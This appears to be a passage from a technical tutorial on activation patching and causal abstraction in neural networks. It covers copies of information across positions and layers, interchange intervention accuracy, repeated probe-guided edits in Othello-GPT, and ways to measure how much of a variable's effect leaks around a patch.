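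One condition philosophers have proposed for including two variables in the same causal model is independent fixability, which requires every combination of their values to be possible. McDonald, in *Causal Models and Metaphysics*, finds this condition in several of Woodward's later papers and in work by others. The copies x₁ and x₂ meet it, because a researcher can use patches to produce all four combinations of their values. Adding the information as another variable violates the condition if the information consists of what the two positions hold, since it then can't be 0 while both hold a 1. A causal model should therefore contain either the information or the copies, rather than list both as rival causes. Woodward (2011), in *Interventionism and Causal Exclusion*, traces a similar mistake in arguments against higher-level causes to wrong assumptions about what to hold fixed.

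McDonald adds that the answer depends on what may vary. In one example, a switch sends a train down the left or the right track, and both lead to the station. A single train can't occupy both tracks, so whether the left track is occupied and whether the right track is occupied are not separate variables. They would be separate if there could have been a second train. The same applies to a network's copies. They always agree in ordinary runs of the toy model, so the combination x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 1 never occurs, but a patch makes it possible.

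Different sets of variables can thus lead to different causal claims about the same network. In 2003, Woodward explicitly defined causes relative to a chosen set of variables. He later removed this relativity from his most general notion of cause, a change that *Variable relativity of causation is good* (2022) examines.

Separate variables are clearly better for reader C, which checks whether the two copies agree. C's output depends on each of x₁ and x₂, but it would be constant in a model with only v. Separate variables are also better for the lookbacks that Prakash and colleagues described, because treating the pointer and the address as one variable would hide the comparison that produces the answer.

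### Aligning a variable with a set of sites

Causal abstraction makes these choices precise. A researcher writes down a simple causal model (the high-level model) and tests whether the network behaves like it under interventions. For the toy model with reader A or B, the high-level model could have an input V, an intermediate variable X equal to V, and an output Y equal to X.

An alignment, as Geiger and colleagues define it, sorts the network's low-level variables, here the activations at individual sites, into non-overlapping groups. There is one group for each high-level variable and a leftover group for activations that correspond to none. The alignment also includes a map for each high-level variable that translates the state of its group into a value of that variable.

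Geiger and colleagues build the map for an intermediate variable from ordinary runs. They take the state of the group on some input and assign it the value that the variable has in the high-level model on the matching input. States that no input produces get no value. If the group for X contains both positions after layer 2, the map is

(0, 0) → X = 0

(1, 1) → X = 1

(0, 1) and (1, 0) → undefined

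A network intervention counts as setting X to 0 only if the network states compatible with it translate into exactly the high-level states in which X is 0. Overwriting both positions with 0 meets this condition, but overwriting only position 1 does not, because that is also compatible with (0, 1), which has no translation. In this framework, the incomplete patch is a valid intervention on the network but doesn't correspond to any intervention on X.

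A researcher who doesn't know about the copy would align X with position 1 alone and leave position 2 in the leftover group. Every state then has a translation, and the patch counts as setting X to 0. The missed copy makes the network disagree with the high-level model, which predicts an output of 0. The network outputs 0.5 with reader A and 1 with reader B.

### Interchange intervention accuracy

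Researchers measure this disagreement with interchange intervention accuracy, the share of interchange interventions after which the network and the high-level model give the same output. For patches with one source run,

accuracy = (number of base–source pairs with N(b, s) = H(b, s)) / (number of pairs)

Here N(b, s) is the network's output on base input b after the researcher patches the aligned sites with activations from source input s. H(b, s) is the high-level model's output on b after the researcher sets X to the value it takes on s. In the toy model, H(b, s) is the source value. The table covers all four (b, s) pairs, with patches after layer 2.

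| Base v | Source v | High-level model | Both positions, either reader | Position 1 only, reader A | Position 1 only, reader B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **Accuracy** | | | **1** | **0.5** | **0.75** |

Leaving out the second copy lowers the accuracy from 1 to 0.5 with reader A and 0.75 with reader B. These scores overstate the patch's effect, because the base and source values are the same in half of the pairs, so a patch that did nothing would also score 0.5. On the pairs whose values differ, patching position 1 alone scores 0 with reader A and 0.5 with reader B. Researchers should either leave out pairs with matching values or report the score of a patch that has no effect.

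Accuracy can also be high when a patch misses a copy. In language models, researchers often compare only the model's top answer, which amounts to rounding the output. Suppose a component reads the variable with a weight of 0.6 on position 1 and 0.4 on position 2, and the researcher rounds the result to 0 or 1. Patching position 1 alone then produces the predicted answer for every pair, so the accuracy is 1, even though 0.4 of the variable's effect still comes from the copy at position 2. The normalized effect is 0.6, which shows that the patch is incomplete, so both numbers are worth reporting.

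The score also depends on the hypothesis. Suppose the high-level model has two intermediate variables, P and Q, aligned with positions 1 and 2, and its output is their maximum. The state (0, 1) now corresponds to P = 0 and Q = 1, because each position on its own takes both values in ordinary runs. With reader B, patching position 1 alone scores 1 under this model, although the same patch scored 0.75 when a single variable represented the information.

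Even a perfect score doesn't show that the researcher has found the only place where the network holds the variable. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* tested only two candidate algorithms on a tiny network trained to compute exclusive-or, with two hidden layers of three neurons each. Both algorithms aligned perfectly with the network, each in several places.

Some methods also learn how to translate activations into high-level variables, which creates another way to get a high score. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that, under fairly weak assumptions, a sufficiently flexible translation can align any network with any algorithm. They reached 100% accuracy on a task like the one with John and Mary, using untrained language models with random weights. Researchers whose accuracy is low because they missed a copy could therefore raise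 it by making the translation more flexible, without finding the copy. Patches that exchange whole recorded vectors avoid this problem because they involve no learned translation.

### States that no input produces

Every patch that changes a single copy is open to the objection that it puts the network in a state ordinary text would never produce. Copies normally match, but after such a patch, position 1 might hold a 0 while position 2 holds a 1. The network's behavior in that state may tell us little about how it normally works.

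Interpretability experiments often put networks into states they don't normally reach. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, tested three popular types of intervention and found that all of them moved activations away from their usual distribution. In their geometric example, the normal states form a disc of radius r around the origin. Taking the first coordinate from the state (r, 0) and the second from (0, r) gives (r, r), which is r√2 from the center and therefore outside the disc, even though each coordinate is normal by itself. Patching one copy of the information similarly combines values that are normal at their own positions but don't normally occur together.

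If the claim is about the information, the objection is correct, and the remedy is to patch all the copies together. Even this doesn't guarantee a normal state, because the inserted vectors also carry other content from the source sentence, which may not fit the rest of the base sentence.

To test a claim about how the network combines its copies, the researcher needs mixed states, in which the copies differ. In ordinary runs x₁ and x₂ both equal v, so a reader that averages them, one that takes the maximum and one that ignores position 2 all output v. Setting x₁ to 0 and x₂ to 1 distinguishes these readers, because they then output 0.5, 1 and 0 respectively.

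The network may, however, respond to the disagreement itself. Grant and colleagues distinguish harmless departures, such as changes that later layers ignore, from pernicious ones, which activate normally inactive pathways or change behavior in ways the experiment doesn't detect. Whether a departure does harm depends on the claim being tested. For example, a researcher who replaced a 1 with a 0 only at position 1 would see reader C's output fall from 1 to 0, and might conclude that the output matches the value at that position. Testing all four combinations of x₁ and x₂ prevents this mistake, because reader C outputs 1 for both (0, 0) and (1, 1). Researchers can rarely test every combination in a large network, so some uncertainty about mixed states will remain.

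### Matching the target to the claim

The claim that a model uses a person's name to choose its answer is about information, so testing it requires a patch that covers every copy of the name. If the patch misses a copy, a small effect is weak evidence of how much the name matters. The weaker claim that the name makes some difference needs only a soft intervention. A clear change in the output supports that claim even if the patch missed a copy, as long as the other content of the inserted vector can't explain the change.

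Some claims are about a single vector, and describe what one site contributes while the rest of the network stays as it was. Patching that site is the right experiment for such a claim, but the conclusion has to name the layer and the background. For example, it could be "After layer 10, changing the first position alone doesn't change the answer to this sentence."

To test a claim about how a model compares or combines two copies, a researcher needs a separate variable for each copy. The researcher has to change each copy while holding the other fixed, and then change both. Prakash and colleagues did part of this when they repeated their swap with the drink tokens held fixed.

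The claim that a model stores a name at one position and nowhere else is harder to establish, because it concerns both the information and where it is stored. Patching that position can show that later layers use the information there, but it can't rule out copies elsewhere.

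## Choosing which positions and layers to patch

A patch that covers more positions and layers replaces more copies of the information, but it also carries over more of the source sentence. In the Marie and Clara example, layer 4 copies the name from the first position to "doctor", and layer 16 copies it from "doctor" to the final position, where the model produces the answer. The table shows how different interventions on the Marie sentence affect the name. All the patches insert activations from the Clara sentence.

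| Intervention | Name at "doctor" when layer 16 reads it | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| First position after layer 10 | Marie | Marie |
| "doctor" after layer 2 | Marie | Marie |
| "doctor" after layer 10 | Clara | Clara |
| First position after each of layers 2 to 6 | Clara | Clara |
| First position after layer 10 and every later layer | Marie | Marie |
| First position and "doctor" after layer 10 | Clara | Clara |
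| Every position after layer 10 | Clara | Clara |
| "Clara" as the input token | Clara | Clara |
| No attention from "doctor" to the first position in layer 4 | none | neither name |

### One position, at one layer or many

Patching a single site disturbs the network least, but it leaves every copy at other positions unchanged, and later layers can copy the original information back into the patched position. The patch at "doctor" after layer 10 works only because nothing in the example reads the name from anywhere else. If another attention head read the first position directly, it would still retrieve the name Marie.

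Patches at the position that produces the answer are especially likely to fail in early layers. In *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* (2026), researchers gave a language model 100 pairs of game boards with different best moves and patched only the answer position. When they patched after layer 25 of 28, the model chose the other board's best move in 66 pairs, compared with 10 without a patch and 12 when the activations came from an unrelated board. The same patch at layers 13, 17 and 21 had no effect. The researchers conclude that the late layers turn the board into a move. But the results would be the same if the model worked out the move earlier, at other positions, and copied it to the answer position only after layer 21.

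Overwriting one position at several consecutive layers prevents the network from restoring the old value there until after the last patched layer. Any position that reads from it at the patched layers receives the new value, which is why the patch on layers 2 to 6 changes the answer. Copies of the old value made before the first patched layer remain, and the overwritten position can read from them again after the last one. Each additional patched layer also discards what the network would have computed at that position from the rest of the base sentence.

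The required window width depends on what the network writes to the position, which may include more than attention output. *What Does a Temporal Benchmark Score Measure?* (2026) shuffled the frames of videos and then restored the activations from the original order at the video's token positions. One of the models it studied, Qwen3-VL, adds further image features at those positions inside each of layers 0, 1 and 2. A patch at the input to layer 0 therefore doesn't remove the shuffled features added afterward. The paper also patched the inputs to all three layers, but each layer adds its features after the patch acts, so those from layer 2 probably remain. A patch at the input to layer 3 would overwrite them.

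A researcher can also patch one position from a chosen layer to the last. This prevents re-reading at that position but not early copying. In the table, holding the first position at Clara from layer 10 onward still gives the answer "Marie".

At the final position, a patch like this always gives the source run's answer, because it includes the vector after the last layer. The result is therefore not evidence about any particular variable.

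### Several positions, the input token and attention

Patching several positions at one layer replaces the copies at all of them at once, so the old value can't be copied back from one to another. This is why patching Laya's markers, names and descriptions together worked even during the handover, when only part of the name had been copied to the markers. Copies at unpatched positions remain. Each added position also brings in other content from the source sentence, such as its grammar or a second person it mentions.

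Patching every position at one layer removes all copies, but the rest of the run is then identical to the source run.

Swapping the input token changes the variable before the network copies it, so every later copy changes too. If several tokens express the variable, the researcher has to swap all of them. For example, if the researcher changes "Marie" to "John" but leaves a later "she", that token still carries the old gender. Researchers can use the swap to measure the variable's full effect and compare smaller patches against it. But the swap changes everything the network computes from the token, so it can't show where the information is later.

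Blocking attention from one position to another stops information from moving directly between them, without inserting any new values. The old value stays where it was and can still reach the second position through a third. The block also stops everything else the head would have moved between the two positions. Because a head's attention weights add up to 1, the usual way of blocking makes the head attend more to other positions, which may change the output for unrelated reasons.

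Blocking attention can also make up for patching slightly too early. In the earlier example of a gradual handover, the researcher patched the receiving position after layer 5, but layer 6 then added 0.3 of the old name. If the researcher also blocks attention to the original position in layer 6, the receiving position holds 0.7 of the new name and none of the old one. If a failed patch works once attention is blocked, it probably failed because the receiving position re-read the original one.

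### Editing one square in Othello-GPT

One of the clearest early examples of an edit that has to cover several layers comes from a model trained on Othello, a two-player game on an 8-by-8 board. Players trap lines of opposing discs between two of their own, and the trapped discs change color. For *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained an eight-layer decoder, Othello-GPT, on 20 million games of random legal moves. Each token was a move, and the training data didn't include the board or the rules. After training, the model's top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time.

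Li and colleagues then trained probes to read the state of each square from the vector at the latest move. At layer 7, the probes were wrong about 1.7% of the time, compared with about 26% for a network with random weights. To test whether the model used this information, the researchers changed the vector until the probe reported a different color on one square. They used gradient descent, which repeatedly takes a small step in the direction that reduces the error:

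x′ = x − α · ∂L/∂x

Here x is the vector at the latest move, L measures how far the probe's reading is from the desired board, and α sets the size of the step. This edit differs from ordinary activation patching because it uses no source run and is meant to change only one fact in the vector.

They expected an edit at a single layer to be ineffective because later layers also take input from the vectors at earlier moves, which still encode the unedited board. They therefore edited the vector at a chosen layer, let the model compute the next layer, edited the result, and repeated this through layer 8.

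In an example from their appendix, they changed the color of the disc on square C4 after layer 5, and the probe showed the new color. After layer 6, before the next edit, the probe showed the original color again. Once they had repeated the edit at a few more layers, the model stopped restoring the original color.

The natural explanation is that layer 6 restored the color by re-reading it from earlier moves, which is the reason Li and colleagues give for editing several layers. The example alone doesn't prove this, because the edit changed only what the probe could read. Layer 6 might instead have restored the color from other information in the same vector.

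To measure the effect, they took the model's top N predictions, where N is the number of legal moves on the edited board, and counted as errors both the illegal moves among them and the legal moves missing from them. Editing from layer 4 onward cut the average number of errors from 2.68 to 0.12 on 1,000 positions reachable in normal play, and from 2.59 to 0.06 on 1,000 positions that no legal game could produce. The second result is harder to explain by memorized games, because the model can't have seen those boards in training.

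The starting layer could be too early or too late. Li and colleagues found that the earliest layers did not yet represent the board reliably, so editing them was risky. If they started in the deepest layers, the probe decoded the new board, but too little computation remained for the model to work out new moves. Layer 4 is the best start in their main results, while an appendix gives layer 5, with an error of 0.22 on the reachable positions. The errors for both starts are far below 2.68, so the exact choice seems to matter less than avoiding the two extremes.

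Each vector holds the whole board, so an edit meant for one square could also change others. Li and colleagues tried penalizing these unintended changes, with a penalty weight between 0 and 0.9. The error was 0.22 without the penalty and ranged from 0.19 to 0.77 with it, in no clear pattern.

### Why repeating the edit works

Li and colleagues returned to this experiment in their 2025 paper on world models. They note that editing the latest move at only one layer has a weaker effect, because information from the unedited earlier moves still reaches later layers. They describe the repeated edit as an ensemble of edits at different layers, each covering only part of a cut set.

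This account leaves out that a probe-guided edit, unlike a patch, changes only part of a vector. The five edited vectors include the one at the latest move after layer 8, which is a cut set by itself, so overwriting that whole vector would guarantee a new output. But the edit changes only the part that the probe reads as the board, and by layer 8 the vector also contains moves the model has already computed from the old board. The edit leaves that information in place, so the cut-set guarantee doesn't apply. The repeated edit probably works because it corrects the board each time a layer restores the old color, early enough for the following layers to use the correction.

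A simpler form of the edit works about as well. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that Othello-GPT represents discs as "mine" or "yours", relative to the player whose turn it is, instead of black or white. Using these labels, a linear probe could read the board with up to 99.6% accuracy. To change a square, they added the probe's direction for "mine", "yours" or "empty" to the vector at every layer. This cut the average error from 2.723 to 0.10 for flipped discs and from 2.73 to 0.02 for erased ones.

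In experiments that edited fewer layers, the model changed its predictions only after enough edits. This may be because information from earlier layers remains in the residual stream, or because the model repairs its own computation after an intervention.

A third possibility is that the edits add up. Each layer adds to a running total, so adding the same vector at eight layers changes the total at the last layer much more than a single addition would. Editing more layers therefore also makes the edit stronger. To separate the effect of strength from the effect of the number of layers, a researcher could compare the repeated edit with a single edit of the same total strength.

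Li and colleagues suggested in the 2025 paper that a future method might have a strong effect by editing all positions at one layer. The discovery of "mine" and "yours" also complicates this suggestion, because the players alternate and a black disc is "mine" at one move and "yours" at the next. An edit across all positions would have to alternate in the same way. Researchers would also have to choose the disc's color at each earlier point in the game, since those positions describe earlier boards.

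Changing the input instead isn't easy, because replacing a move can make later moves illegal. When Nanda and colleagues replaced moves to study how the model tracks empty squares, they had to make sure every altered game stayed legal.

### When one layer is enough

Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023), in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, edited Othello-GPT at only one layer. They took two versions of a game that differed only in the latest move. In one version, they changed the vector at that move until a linear probe decoded the board from the other version. They then compared the model's next-move scores in the two versions using cosine similarity, which measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction, and averaged the results over 50 games.

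The edit worked mostly in the middle layers and early in the game. In the last two layers it had no apparent effect, even though the probe decoded the board there with 99.5% accuracy. Hazineh and colleagues didn't count wrong moves in this test, so their results can't be compared directly with the error of 0.12.

Their test also avoids the main difficulty Li and colleagues faced, which is that when an edit flips an older disc, earlier positions may still record its old color. The two versions compared in the newer test share every earlier move, so the vectors at those positions are identical and later layers can't recover the replaced move from them.

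This also means that overwriting the whole vector at the latest move would have been a complete intervention at any layer. The failure in the last two layers must therefore come from information the edit left in that vector, probably the moves the model had already computed, and not from missed copies at other positions. Hazineh and colleagues similarly suggest that the model finishes computing the board state in the middle layers and uses it there.

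They suggest that the late-game failure may occur because the model switches to surface statistics (simple patterns in the moves) and stops using the board. Results from Nanda and colleagues make this less likely. On 1,000 late-game positions, editing every layer cut the average error from 1.988 to 0.112, so the model was still using the board. But Nanda and colleagues also found that, late in the game, the model often identifies the legal moves at an earlier layer than the one where it finishes computing the board. A single edit in the middle of the network may therefore come too late, while editing every layer also changes the early ones.

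In *MetaOthello*, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) tested both approaches on models trained on pairs of Othello-like games. To change single squares, they added probe directions at all eight layers. They warn that this maximizes the strength of the edit but may make it too strong.

Intervening at one layer was enough for a different change. One of their pairs was ordinary Othello and a version with scrambled tokens, where each token stood for a different square. The researchers gave the model an ordinary game, rotated its activations at one layer into the form used for the scrambled game, and checked whether it predicted the right moves for the scrambled game. On their scale, 1 is a perfect match and 0 is random guessing. The model scored −2.9 without the rotation and close to 1 when they applied it at any one of layers 1 to 7.

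The likely reason is that the rotation changed every position, so later layers had no unrotated activations to read. Chawla and colleagues fitted the rotation on activations from all positions and scored it throughout the game, which suggests that they applied it to the whole layer. At layer 8, the rotation worked for the first prediction but got worse as the game went on. Chawla and colleagues explain that no layers remain after layer 8 to redo the computation.

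They also tried to change the model's representation of which game was being played, when the moves so far were legal in both. For ordinary Othello and a variant in which only the outermost trapped discs flip, adding a vector worked at layer 5 but had little effect at layers 1 to 4 or 6 to 8. For a variant that removes trapped discs from the board, it worked at layers 2 and 3 but had essentially no effect at layer 5. The models had the same architecture, so even then a layer that works for one variable may not work for another.

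### The cost of patching everything

Patching every position at a layer always gives a normalized effect of 1, so a plot of these results across layers would be a flat line.

*Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues, 2026) uses restricted patches for this reason. The researchers asked a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model to choose between investments, such as $20,000 in six months or $500,000 in ten years, often with a stated time horizon. They patched the residual stream only at the last token before the model's choice, because patching all positions would have been "uninformative".

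In a comparison of nine Qwen models, patching the last token recovered half of the effect at about 65% to 70% of the network's depth and all of it by 80%. This shows roughly where in the network the last token starts to hold the information that the choice depends on. It doesn't show that the model computes its preference at that depth, because patching the same token earlier would fail if later layers copied the original information back into it from other tokens.

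In a related experiment, Rios-Sialer and colleagues patched all positions at once, but only the output of one attention layer or one MLP. This replaces what that layer adds to the residual stream, so the patch misses everything the lower layers have already written there. The result can therefore vary from layer to layer, whereas patching the whole residual stream at all positions gives the same result at every layer.

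Patching a single attention layer also had a much smaller effect in larger models. Patching the best layer recovered about 0.86 to 0.92 of the effect in the smallest models, but only about 0.18 to 0.30 in models with 4 to 14 billion parameters. Rios-Sialer and colleagues conclude that larger models spread the computation over more layers. They caution that the exact numbers for the smallest models may be unreliable, because those models may barely distinguish the two prompts, which would make the denominator of the normalized effect close to zero.

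Patching many positions also requires a counterpart for each of them in the source run. The investment prompts varied in length because "8 months" and "5 centuries" can take different numbers of tokens. Rios-Sialer and colleagues used the prompts' section headings as fixed points and matched the positions between them in proportion:

p′ = a′ + (p − a) / (b − a) · (b′ − a′)

Here a and b are the fixed points on either side of position p in one prompt, and a′ and b′ are the matching points in the other. This mapping keeps each section aligned, but within a section it may pair a word with a neighbor of its true counterpart. The related experiment avoided this problem by using prompts of exactly 34 tokens.

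A researcher can also limit what a patch transfers by replacing only part of each vector. *Time in the Residual Stream* (2026) compared replacing whole vectors with changing them only along one direction, the difference between the average activations for long and short time horizons. In one model, the narrow patch had almost no effect at any layer, although the full patch had an effect of typical size. Either the direction didn't capture the information the model used, or the full patch's effect came from other content.

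A patch along a single direction could cover every position at a layer without making the rest of the run identical to the source run, but it would remove only the copies that use that direction. The same fact can be encoded differently at different positions, as the alternation of "mine" and "yours" shows, so the patch would miss some copies.

### Searching for a small sufficient set

The safest way to find a smaller patch is to begin with one that is certain to work and remove sites from it:

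1. Choose a layer, and patch every position from the first token that differs between the base and source sentences. The normalized effect should be 1. If it isn't, the patching code has an error.
2. Decide how much of the effect the smaller patch must keep, for example 0.95.
3. Leave out one site and run the patch again on many pairs of sentences. If the effect stays above the limit, remove that site for good. Otherwise, put it back.
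4. Continue until no remaining site can be left out.
5. Test the final set on new pairs.

The limit in the second step should apply to the total loss since the start. If the researcher accepts a loss of 0.01 at each removal, 20 removals could reduce the effect to 0.8 without any single removal looking important. The last step uses new pairs because, after many comparisons, some sites will have dropped out only by chance.

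Starting from the full set also finds copies that a search from single sites would miss. Reader B outputs the larger of two values, so replacing a single 1 with a 0 has no effect, and a researcher who tries to add the most effective site first can't tell which one to choose. Removing sites from the full set identifies both positions, because the effect falls from 1 to 0 if either is left out.

The researcher should run the search in both directions. If both positions hold a 0 and the patch inserts a 1, patching either position alone gives the full effect, so the search would drop one of them from the patch and leave its old value in place. Keeping a site if it matters in either direction prevents this mistake in this example.

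If patching more sites never reduces the effect, one pass of trying to leave out each site in turn is enough, because a site that is needed in a larger set is still needed after other sites are removed. For prompts of 34 tokens, this takes at most 34 patched runs per pair of sentences and direction. For longer texts, the researcher can first try leaving out whole sentences. When a component compares two copies, as in the lookbacks that Prakash and colleagues described, patching an extra site can create a mismatch and reduce the effect. The search then needs further passes, and trying to leave out pairs of sites may help.

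The search may have more than one correct result. In the example of Marie and Clara, patching the first position after layer 2 is sufficient, and so is patching "doctor" after layer 10. Even within one layer, the result can depend on the order in which the researcher removes sites.

Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg found something similar for layers in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (2026). They asked two models with 8 billion parameters to complete sentences such as "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is". They searched for a set of layers that could process the person's name and still produce the right answer, and from which no layer could be removed. For most facts, they found at least two such sets. The alternatives were longer and extended deeper into the network than the ones the models normally use. Their search built up a set of layers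 instead of removing sites from a patch, but a patch from which no site can be removed may likewise not be the smallest or the only one that works.

Researchers can check for alternatives by repeating the search with the sites in several random orders. Sites that appear in every result are the most clearly necessary for the patch at that layer. Repeating the search at different layers can also show how the information moves. If layers 4, 5 and 6 together copy a name to a new position, the search should find only the original position before layer 4, both positions while the copying is in progress, and only the new position after layer 6, provided that no later layer reads the name from the original position.

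## Testing whether the patch fully set the variable

A patch that keeps 95% of the full effect may still leave the old value in use somewhere, and part of its effect may come from other content in the source sentence. Under Woodward's switch condition, the base input no longer determines the target variable. To test this more directly, a researcher can keep the inserted activations fixed, change the variable in the base input, and see whether the output still changes.

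### Measuring the leak

Take two base inputs, b₀ and b₁, that differ only in the target variable. Write Y(b) for the network's output on b, and Y(b | s) for its output on b when the patched sites hold activations from a source run s. The measure follows in three steps:

1. Without a patch, switching from b₀ to b₁ changes the output by Y(b₁) − Y(b₀). This is the variable's normal effect.
2. With the patch, the same switch changes the output by Y(b₁ | s) − Y(b₀ | s). The inserted activations are the same in both runs, so this difference can only come from base values that reached the output around the patch.
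3. Dividing the remaining difference by the normal one gives the share of the effect that survives:

leak = [Y(b₁ | s) − Y(b₀ | s)] / [Y(b₁) − Y(b₀)]

A complete intervention has a leak of 0, and a patch that does nothing has a leak of 1.

In the example of Marie and Clara, the researcher could add a third sentence about Anna. Suppose the output is the score for "Marie" minus the score for "Anna", which is +5 on the Marie sentence and −5 on the Anna sentence. The researcher inserts Clara's activations at the first position after layer 10 in both sentences and gets +4 and −4. The gap between the two outputs has shrunk only from 10 to 8, so the leak is 0.8. If patching "doctor" as well brings the outputs to +0.1 and −0.1, the leak falls to 0.02.

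The source can also be one of the two base inputs, such as b₀. Inserting b₀'s own activations into b₀ changes nothing, so the leak equals 1 minus the normalized effect of patching from b₀ into b₁. This equality no longer holds when the source sentence differs from the base in other ways, because the normalized effect then includes the influence of the extra content, whereas in the leak that content enters both patched runs and largely cancels out.

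In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) give an example with a leak of about one half. They gave a small Qwen model a positive and a negative version of each movie review, which differed in an adjective and a verb. Patching either word at layer 2 moved the answer about half as far as patching the whole layer, because the model still read the other word from the base run.

### Inserting each value in turn

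The leak can depend on which value the researcher inserts. The table gives the results for the toy model when the patch overwrites position 1 after layer 2 has copied the value v to position 2. Reader A averages the two positions and reader B takes their maximum. The normal effect of v is 1 for both readers.

| Reader | Inserted value | Output when the base v is 0 | Output when the base v is 1 | Leak |
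|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| A | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

With reader B, a researcher who inserted only a 1 would wrongly conclude that the patch is complete. The test has to include both values because nobody knows in advance how a network combines its copies.

The gap between the two leaks has a name in causal mediation analysis, the study of how much of an effect passes through a given intermediate variable. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, split the total effect of changing an input from a corrupted to a clean version into three parts:

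total effect = PIE + PDE + INT

PIE, the pure indirect effect, is the change from inserting the clean activations into the corrupted run. PDE, the pure direct effect, is the difference that remains between the two inputs when both carry the corrupted activations. INT is the interaction, which measures how far the effect of the patched activations depends on the state of the rest of the network. Dividing by the total effect turns these into leaks:

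leak with the corrupted value inserted = PDE / total effect

leak with the clean value inserted = 1 − PIE / total effect

The second leak minus the first equals INT divided by the total effect. For reader B, with v = 1 as the clean input, PIE and PDE are both 1 and INT is −1, so the leaks are 1 and 0, as in the table.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that the interaction vanishes if the later computation adds the effects of the patched activations to the effects of everything that bypasses them. Its possible size also shrinks as the two inputs become more alike. They ranked the attention heads of GPT-2 small on the task with John and Mary, once by inserting clean activations and once by inserting corrupted ones. The two rankings correlated at 0.92 when the corrupted sentence only swapped the names, and at 0.51 when it differed more. In GPT-2 medium the correlation fell as low as 0.15. Using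 similar inputs therefore makes the result depend less on the inserted value, but it is still necessary to try both clean and corrupted activations.

Reader C checks whether the two copies agree. It outputs 1 for both base inputs, so the normal effect is 0 and the leak, which has the normal effect as its denominator, is undefined. But with position 1 held at 0, switching the base v from 0 to 1 changes the output from 1 to 0. Reporting the raw differences in the numerator and denominator separately shows this change, and also shows when a tiny denominator has inflated the ratio.

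### Effects larger than the total

An incomplete patch can produce more than 100% of the total effect. When Tanyel and Ayvaz patched both the adjective and the verb of the movie reviews in the 410-million-parameter Pythia model, they got about 120% of the total effect at layer 14 and about 122% at layer 15. The average leak is therefore about −0.2, which means the output still depended on the base review, but in the opposite direction from usual. This happened in only one of the seven models they tested, so it may be uncommon for patches that replace whole vectors.

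Overshooting is much more common when researchers patch only part of a vector. Distributed alignment search trains a direction in activation space and replaces only the vector's component along that direction. Replacing the whole vector at the final position after the last layer gives exactly 100% of the total effect. In the small Qwen model, replacing only the component along a trained direction there gave 300%.

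Tanyel and Ayvaz explain this with a vector of two numbers. Changing the variable from 0 to 1 adds (1, 0) to the vector, and the output is the sum of the two numbers. Replacing the whole vector changes the output by 1. Replacing only the component along the direction halfway between (1, 0) and (1, 1) changes the output by 1.207, because the edit also raises the second number, which the input never changes. The component the patch did not replace would have lowered the output by 0.207, so the leak is −0.207.

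They trace most of the excess to training that rewards a larger effect, because most of it disappeared when they trained the direction to match the total effect instead. Researchers who use a learned direction should check that the leak is close to 0 on new pairs, and treat a clearly negative leak as a failure too.

### What a leak of zero can hide

Destroying the target variable also gives a leak of 0. For example, setting the patched activations to zero may remove the old value without putting a new one in its place. To rule this out, a researcher can keep the base input fixed and switch the inserted value instead. The output should then change by about the normal amount.

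Patching every position at one layer passes both checks, even though it replaces the whole sentence. The researcher can detect this by applying the leak formula to a property the patch should have left alone. For example, the researcher can keep Clara's activations in place, change "doctor" to "lawyer" in the base sentence, and measure an output that depends on the profession. A precise patch should give a value near 1 for the profession and near 0 for the name, while patching every position gives 0 for both.

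The test also cannot detect old values that don't affect the measured output. A copy of the name may influence a pronoun several sentences later, or the answer to a question that isn't in the prompt. Comparing the model's full set of next-token probabilities, and letting it generate a few more sentences, would reveal some of these old values.

The choice of base inputs matters for the same reason. Marie and Anna are both usually women's names, so switching between them can't reveal a leftover copy of the person's gender, but adding a pair such as Marie and Paul would.

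Averages can also hide leaks, since a leak of 0.5 on one pair and −0.5 on another average to 0. The researcher should report how much the leak varies between pairs. The researcher can also score whether the model's top answer changes when the base input switches. For scores that can only be 0 or 1, Asiaee mentions exact binomial intervals. If the answer changes in none of 300 randomly chosen pairs, the true rate is below about 1% with 95% confidence, provided the researcher fixed the number of pairs in advance. A researcher who stops as soon as the results look good needs the wider intervals that Asiaee calls confidence sequences, which remain valid however often the researcher checks the results.

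### Validation probes

The leak shows that an old value affected the output, but not where the network stored it. Probes can help locate it. In *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024) used probes to grade edits directly from the edited vector. They trained one set of probes to guide the edits and a separate set, called validation probes, on different data to check the results.

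Their first measure is completeness. A validation probe assigns a probability to each possible value of the target variable. Completeness compares these probabilities, P, with the distribution the edit should have produced, P*:

completeness = 1 − TV(P, P*)

TV is the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of probabilities. Suppose an edit should change a sentence's subject from singular to plural, and the probe then assigns a probability of 0.8 to plural and 0.2 to singular. The intended probabilities are 1 and 0, so the distance is (0.2 + 0.2)/2 = 0.2 and the completeness is 0.8.

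When the edit should remove the information, the intended distribution is uniform. For a variable with k values, Canby and colleagues multiply the distance by k/(k − 1) so that the score still runs from 0 to 1. The same probe output of 0.8 and 0.2 is 0.3 away from an even split, so its completeness is 1 − 2 × 0.3 = 0.4.

Selectivity measures how little the edit changed other properties. For each one, it compares the probe's probabilities before and after the edit:

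selectivity = 1 − TV(P_after, P_before) / m

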